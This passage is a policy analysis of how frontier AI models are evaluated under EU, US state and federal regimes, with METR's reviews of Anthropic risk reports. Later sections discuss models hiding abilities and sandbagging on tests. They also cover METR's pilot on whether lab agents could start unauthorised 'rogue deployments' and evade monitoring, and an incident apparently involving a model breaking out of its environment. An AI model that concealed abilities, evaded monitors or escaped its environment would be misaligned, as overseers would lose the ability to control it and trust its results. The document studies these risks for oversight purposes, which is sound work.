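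The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It has to search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Because the company judges who is qualified and there are so few evaluators, it could often plausibly claim that nobody suitable was available. It must justify that claim to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so an evaluator who answered the call should keep a record of the offer.

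The Code requires the full assessment, including outside evaluation, before a company puts the model on the EU market. During development, it requires only lighter tests, which need not meet the appendix's standards. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider had a right to test it.

### What the regulator sees and what it can do

The company must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, how the company elicited the model's abilities, what access the evaluators had, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are so few that if one run in ten ended in a refusal, they would include no refusals 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and has good reason to when an evaluation includes thousands of agent runs.

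The public sees much less. Companies publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

A company doesn't need approval of the report before it releases a model. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, when people may already have been using the model for three weeks.

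The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, and can order a recall. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if it can't tell from the company's documents whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

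This power covers companies that never signed the Code, and unlike an evaluator's contract, it doesn't depend on the company's consent. But a legal right to the weights is of little use unless the AI Office has staff who can elicit the model's abilities. In 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that normal EU hiring made it hard to attract leading experts.

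### Audits under US state law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws make large developers publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

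Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These companies don't have to be based in Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, which means practically every major one.

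The auditor examines the company's procedures. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary of the audit.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run one week of hacking tests with a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt. If it runs exactly those tests, it has kept its promise, although a larger budget might have revealed a dangerous ability. An auditor could call the small budget a material gap, but a cautious one will probably apply the standard the company wrote. The audit is better at catching broken promises. If the company promised that outsiders would test a helpful-only model and nobody did, the auditor should find out.

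LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also requires the framework to address third-party evaluations and risks from internal use. A company could meet the first requirement by saying when it thinks outside evaluation is worthwhile, so this duty is much weaker than the EU's. But including internal use is valuable, because the EU Code leaves outside evaluation until a model is about to go on sale.

In September 2026, California enacted two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. In their 2025 drafts, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to join a public register. Neither draft required developers to have their models tested. Companies should work from the enacted texts, since bills can change a lot before they pass.

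### Voluntary tests by governments

In the United States, CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. An executive order in early June 2026 established voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to a FedScoop report relayed by the aggregator Your AI Reference in *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Britain's AISI has similar agreements. These tests examine the model directly, which the Illinois audits need not do, but the developer can decline to take part.

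The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump, who signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, has described the general approach as "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord provides for both internal and external auditors to assess safety. External auditors are an advance on pure self-assessment, but a company would face no legal penalty for giving its auditor only three days and no access to the model's chain of thought.

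### How Britain lost access to a model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. It had let American bodies test the model first, but not AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access.

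Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by the time ITPro published its story.

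In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express notes that he did not list them all. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't say whether AISI now had Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

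The dispute shows that a developer's own government can also obstruct outside testing. It is poor evidence that companies were trying to avoid scrutiny, since American testers had Mythos 5.1 and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI had no way to insist on access, even though it had years of experience and a good relationship with Anthropic and, as far as anyone has reported, had broken no rule.

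Testing by one government doesn't fully replace testing by another. For example, AISI found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and another team might not have found it. When only one government tests a model, readers also lose a source of published results. If US officials must go first, a fixed deadline for their review would at least let other institutes know when they could start, and the institutes could share results in the meantime.

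The EU Code wouldn't have helped AISI, because it lets the company choose its evaluators. A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a company could release the model elsewhere first. The EU has the same problem, though avoiding its larger market would cost a company more.

### The FRONTIER Act and American standards

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes duties that increase with company size. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier.

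The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards and management reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a much broader judgment than whether the company follows its own rules. The verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could restrict or suspend the model. But the summary doesn't mention a right to run new tests, so a verifier who suspected weak elicitation after reading the company's transcripts might still need the company's permission to fine-tune the model.

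Congress is unlikely to pass this version. It would stop states from adding their own audit and transparency duties, whereas a revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. The revision's full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that hasn't passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass.

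Unlike the state laws, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report serious incidents, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The EU Code has no such exclusion and requires a company to file an initial report on a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved.

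The US also has no binding standard for how to elicit a model's abilities or how much access to give an evaluator. CAISI's advice on reviewing transcripts is voluntary, as is the International Network's guidance on elicitation. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI in law and had it license the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the July version gave the licensing to a new official in the Commerce Department. In September, two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those guidelines would help organisations manage the agents they use rather than measure what a model can do.

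### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is bound | Who evaluates | Access guaranteed | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | The company and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | "Adequate" access and resources; 20 business days given as an example | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| Commission's powers under the AI Act | All providers of such models, whether or not they signed the Code | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Access on request, backed by fines | No guaranteed publication of test results |
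| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor, who checks procedures | Access for the audit; no required tests of the model | The framework, reports on new models, and an audit summary |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | The company | None for outside evaluators | The framework and reports on new models |
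| CAISI and AISI agreements | Companies that choose to take part | The government institute | Only what the company agrees to provide | Varies from case to case |
| White House Accord | Six companies, with no legal force | Internal and external auditors | None that anyone can enforce | No enforceable duty to publish |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill, not law) | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | An independent auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | For the verifier, unredacted records at any time | The framework, reports on new models, and a redacted audit report |

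## Judge what a finished report supports

Even when the law requires a company to publish a report, readers have to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A conclusion can be true even if the evidence given for it is poor, so when METR reviews a company's risk report, it first grades the evidence and reasoning, then says separately whether it agrees with the claim.

### What a report has to disclose

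In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI listed six things that standards for outside evaluations should require, subject to security and confidentiality.

| Item | What the evaluator should disclose | What a reader can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of an ability or tests safeguards | Whether a low score reflects the model, its filters or a shared set-up that suited it badly |
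| Tasks | Enough detail to show which skills and failures they test | That the score has any bearing on the harm in question |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | That the result applies to the version people will use |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where relevant, cost per success | That the model had stopped improving, or that an attacker couldn't afford a success |
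| Elicitation | How the choice of harness drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim | That a failure shows inability |
| Validity checks | How evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and awareness of the test, and how confirmed cases changed the score | That the passes and failures are real |

Suppose a company reports only that its model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks, or 24%, and that its threshold is 50%. If 15 of the 38 failures were refusals, a model that never refused might have solved up to 27 tasks, or 54%. The model might also have been close to solving others when its tokens ran out. And the 12 successes may include copied answers. So the reader can't tell from the score which side of the threshold the model is on.

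Which items matter most depends on the result. If the score is reassuringly low, a reader should look first at the budget, the elicitation and the number of refusals. If it is alarmingly high, the checks for cheating and contamination matter more.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Like OpenAI's list, it covers the tasks, the tested model and the elicitation. It also covers how people performed on the same test, which OpenAI's list omits. OpenAI's list only briefly addresses two other parts of STREAM, how the test relates to a particular threat and how the developer interpreted the results. But it is more specific about retries, running time and the cost of a success, because OpenAI wrote it with agents in mind.

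Human scores on the same test can change how a reader interprets a model's result. Without them, a reader who learns that a model got 45% on a virology test can't tell whether that is a student's level or a specialist's. A company reporting on biology should follow STREAM and add OpenAI's items on budget and validity wherever the model worked as an agent.

### A survey of 16 people

A report can disclose a good deal and still fail to support its conclusion. METR found this in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

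Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have chosen that answer even if they had each put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

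Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. If a company rechecks only the worrying answers, it will correct mistakes in only one direction.

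Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR said it would have been more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it dropped the complaint from an updated version of the review, but it recommends reading the original.

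The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model needed a stricter tier of safeguards. It labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

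Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. For example, a model might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic also did not explicitly argue that dangerous automation would come to AI research before biology or hacking. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see the argument.

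METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own evaluations had found that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated one of those fields. Anthropic had also privately shared other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

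METR's agreement therefore doesn't support Anthropic's method. The months of public use came after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on them when deciding to release the model. The agreement also doesn't extend to stronger models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the report didn't cover.

METR recommended that future surveys have more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each participant had used the model. It suggested tracking how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on research, which could show acceleration earlier.

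### The August report and the missing evidence

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, and its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic had also set a threshold for acceleration short of full automation. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

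In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but crossing the threshold would mean that the promised protections are due.

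A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), provides the supporting evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal benchmark scores and training data, and held about 15 interviews. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

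Whether this crosses the threshold depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's best guess is about 80%, according to Rodriguez. On a simple reading, 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4 times. So "plausible" is about the strongest word the public figures support, and those figures describe October rather than July.

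Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe which conclusions depended on it, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such rapid acceleration who complained that the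 report "is missing too much".

McCandlish has a good reason to withhold the methods, but readers still can't check whether METR interpreted them correctly. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the full version, about 100 pages long, and publish only whether it agrees with METR and how confident it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

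Some published evidence also needs careful reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the overall rate of progress had only about doubled. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. A reader who took the employees' figure as the company's rate of progress would overstate it by a factor of about six.

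METR's other review of the August report was based only on Anthropic's internal version of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers could check whether the argument made sense, but they had to trust Anthropic about the facts. METR could check many of the facts for the November assessment, but the public has to trust METR.

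### When nobody finds the ability

Better access and a better survey would have fixed many of these faults. But sceptics of testing can point out that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, however hard evaluators try. A cleverer prompt might still reveal the ability, or the model may be hiding it.

A decision about release requires a claim whose strength readers can judge, not proof. An example is "two independent teams each worked for four weeks with fine-tuning access, and neither got past the second stage of the attack". Evaluators can also combine different kinds of evidence, as METR did for Opus 4.6. If tests, examples of mistakes and months of public use all support the same conclusion, one undiscovered prompt is less likely to overturn it.

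This reply works well for a model that is far below a dangerous level. It is weaker near the threshold, where one missed technique could be enough to put the model over it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A lack of public reports is better evidence about some abilities than others. A company that had automated a field of science would probably publicize it, while a criminal who had found a way to make a weapon would keep quiet.

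For the hardest cases, evaluators could isolate the step they think the model can't do, give the model correct answers for every other step, and let an expert help it with the tools. If the model still fails, that failure is much more convincing evidence of inability than a low score on the whole task, and outsiders can check the claim by trying the same step.

### From ability to tendency

A capability test also doesn't show whether a model will cause harm when nobody asks it to. Two models may be equally able to break into a server, but only one may do so to finish an ordinary task.

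A company can partly avoid this question by assuming that any model able to cause serious harm might try to, and choosing its safeguards based on ability alone. This is a sensible default, especially since models often recognise propensity tests. But once most frontier models have that ability, this approach treats them all as equally dangerous, so it doesn't help the company decide how much freedom to give each one.

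Real incidents provide evidence that invented scenarios can't. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, researchers looking for causes would ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

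To answer them, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need to interview staff and have either complete transcripts or the environments to reconstruct what happened. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, so they could realistically do only a narrower investigation.

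Suppose investigators suspect that certain training tasks rewarded a model for breaking out of its environment. The most convincing check would be to repeat part of the training without those tasks and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be expensive for a large model, but trying it on a smaller copy might give a useful first result. Even a thorough investigation covers only behaviour that somebody noticed, so developers would also need to search ordinary use for similar cases.

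### Models at work before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that the danger begins before customers get the model. During internal use, somebody could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer's wishes. A test just before release, after months of internal use, can't prevent any of these during those months.

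METR accepts that testing before release is probably still necessary, because public access lets far more people misuse a model. It also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and forecasting what the next model will be able to do before training it. It wants stronger security, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers as well.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed developers instead of individual models because earlier model tests can't show how a company uses a model or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product launch.

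METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at their means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). A capability score is mainly evidence about means. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a related exercise in which a researcher acted as a misbehaving model and found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

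METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding is weak evidence about the models that companies were using by November.

METR also described weaknesses in the pilot. A company could leave without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, to preserve its relationships with the companies. These choices are understandable in a voluntary pilot, but readers shouldn't take a lack of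 criticism of a company as a sign that it did well.

Periodic assessments also lag behind the models. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, before the review came out. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed except for one jump, but that the internal results made this hard to maintain.

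Companies could reduce the lag by giving evaluators a few figures every month, such as the best internal model's scores, the amount of AI labour spent on research and the number of serious monitoring alerts. An unexpected rise would trigger a full assessment. Evaluators would still have to check the figures occasionally, because the company would collect them.

### New tools after the test

Evaluators can test a model only with the tools and methods available at the time. Months later, a better harness, cheaper tokens or further training may let the same model do things it couldn't before. When Anthropic surveyed employees, it at least asked about improvements over the next three months, but METR was especially sceptical that employees could judge the upper limit of what a model could do when they had hardly used it.

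The company can answer this objection by testing again, but only while the weights stay on its own servers. It can rerun the evaluation when a much better harness appears or when it starts letting customers fine-tune the model, and tighten the safeguards if the score rises. A report on a model kept this way should therefore give an expiry date and name the events that would make the result out of date sooner.

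The other protection is a safety margin, but when METR wrote its elicitation guidelines, it had only rough estimates of how large the margin should be. Companies could get better estimates by keeping their old models and retesting them with each new generation of tools. Suppose five old models gained 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 percentage points in the year after their first tests. A margin of 10 points would have been too small for two of them. A company that plans to publish a model's weights should use the largest gain it has seen as its margin, and probably add to it, because it can't withdraw the model if the margin is too small.
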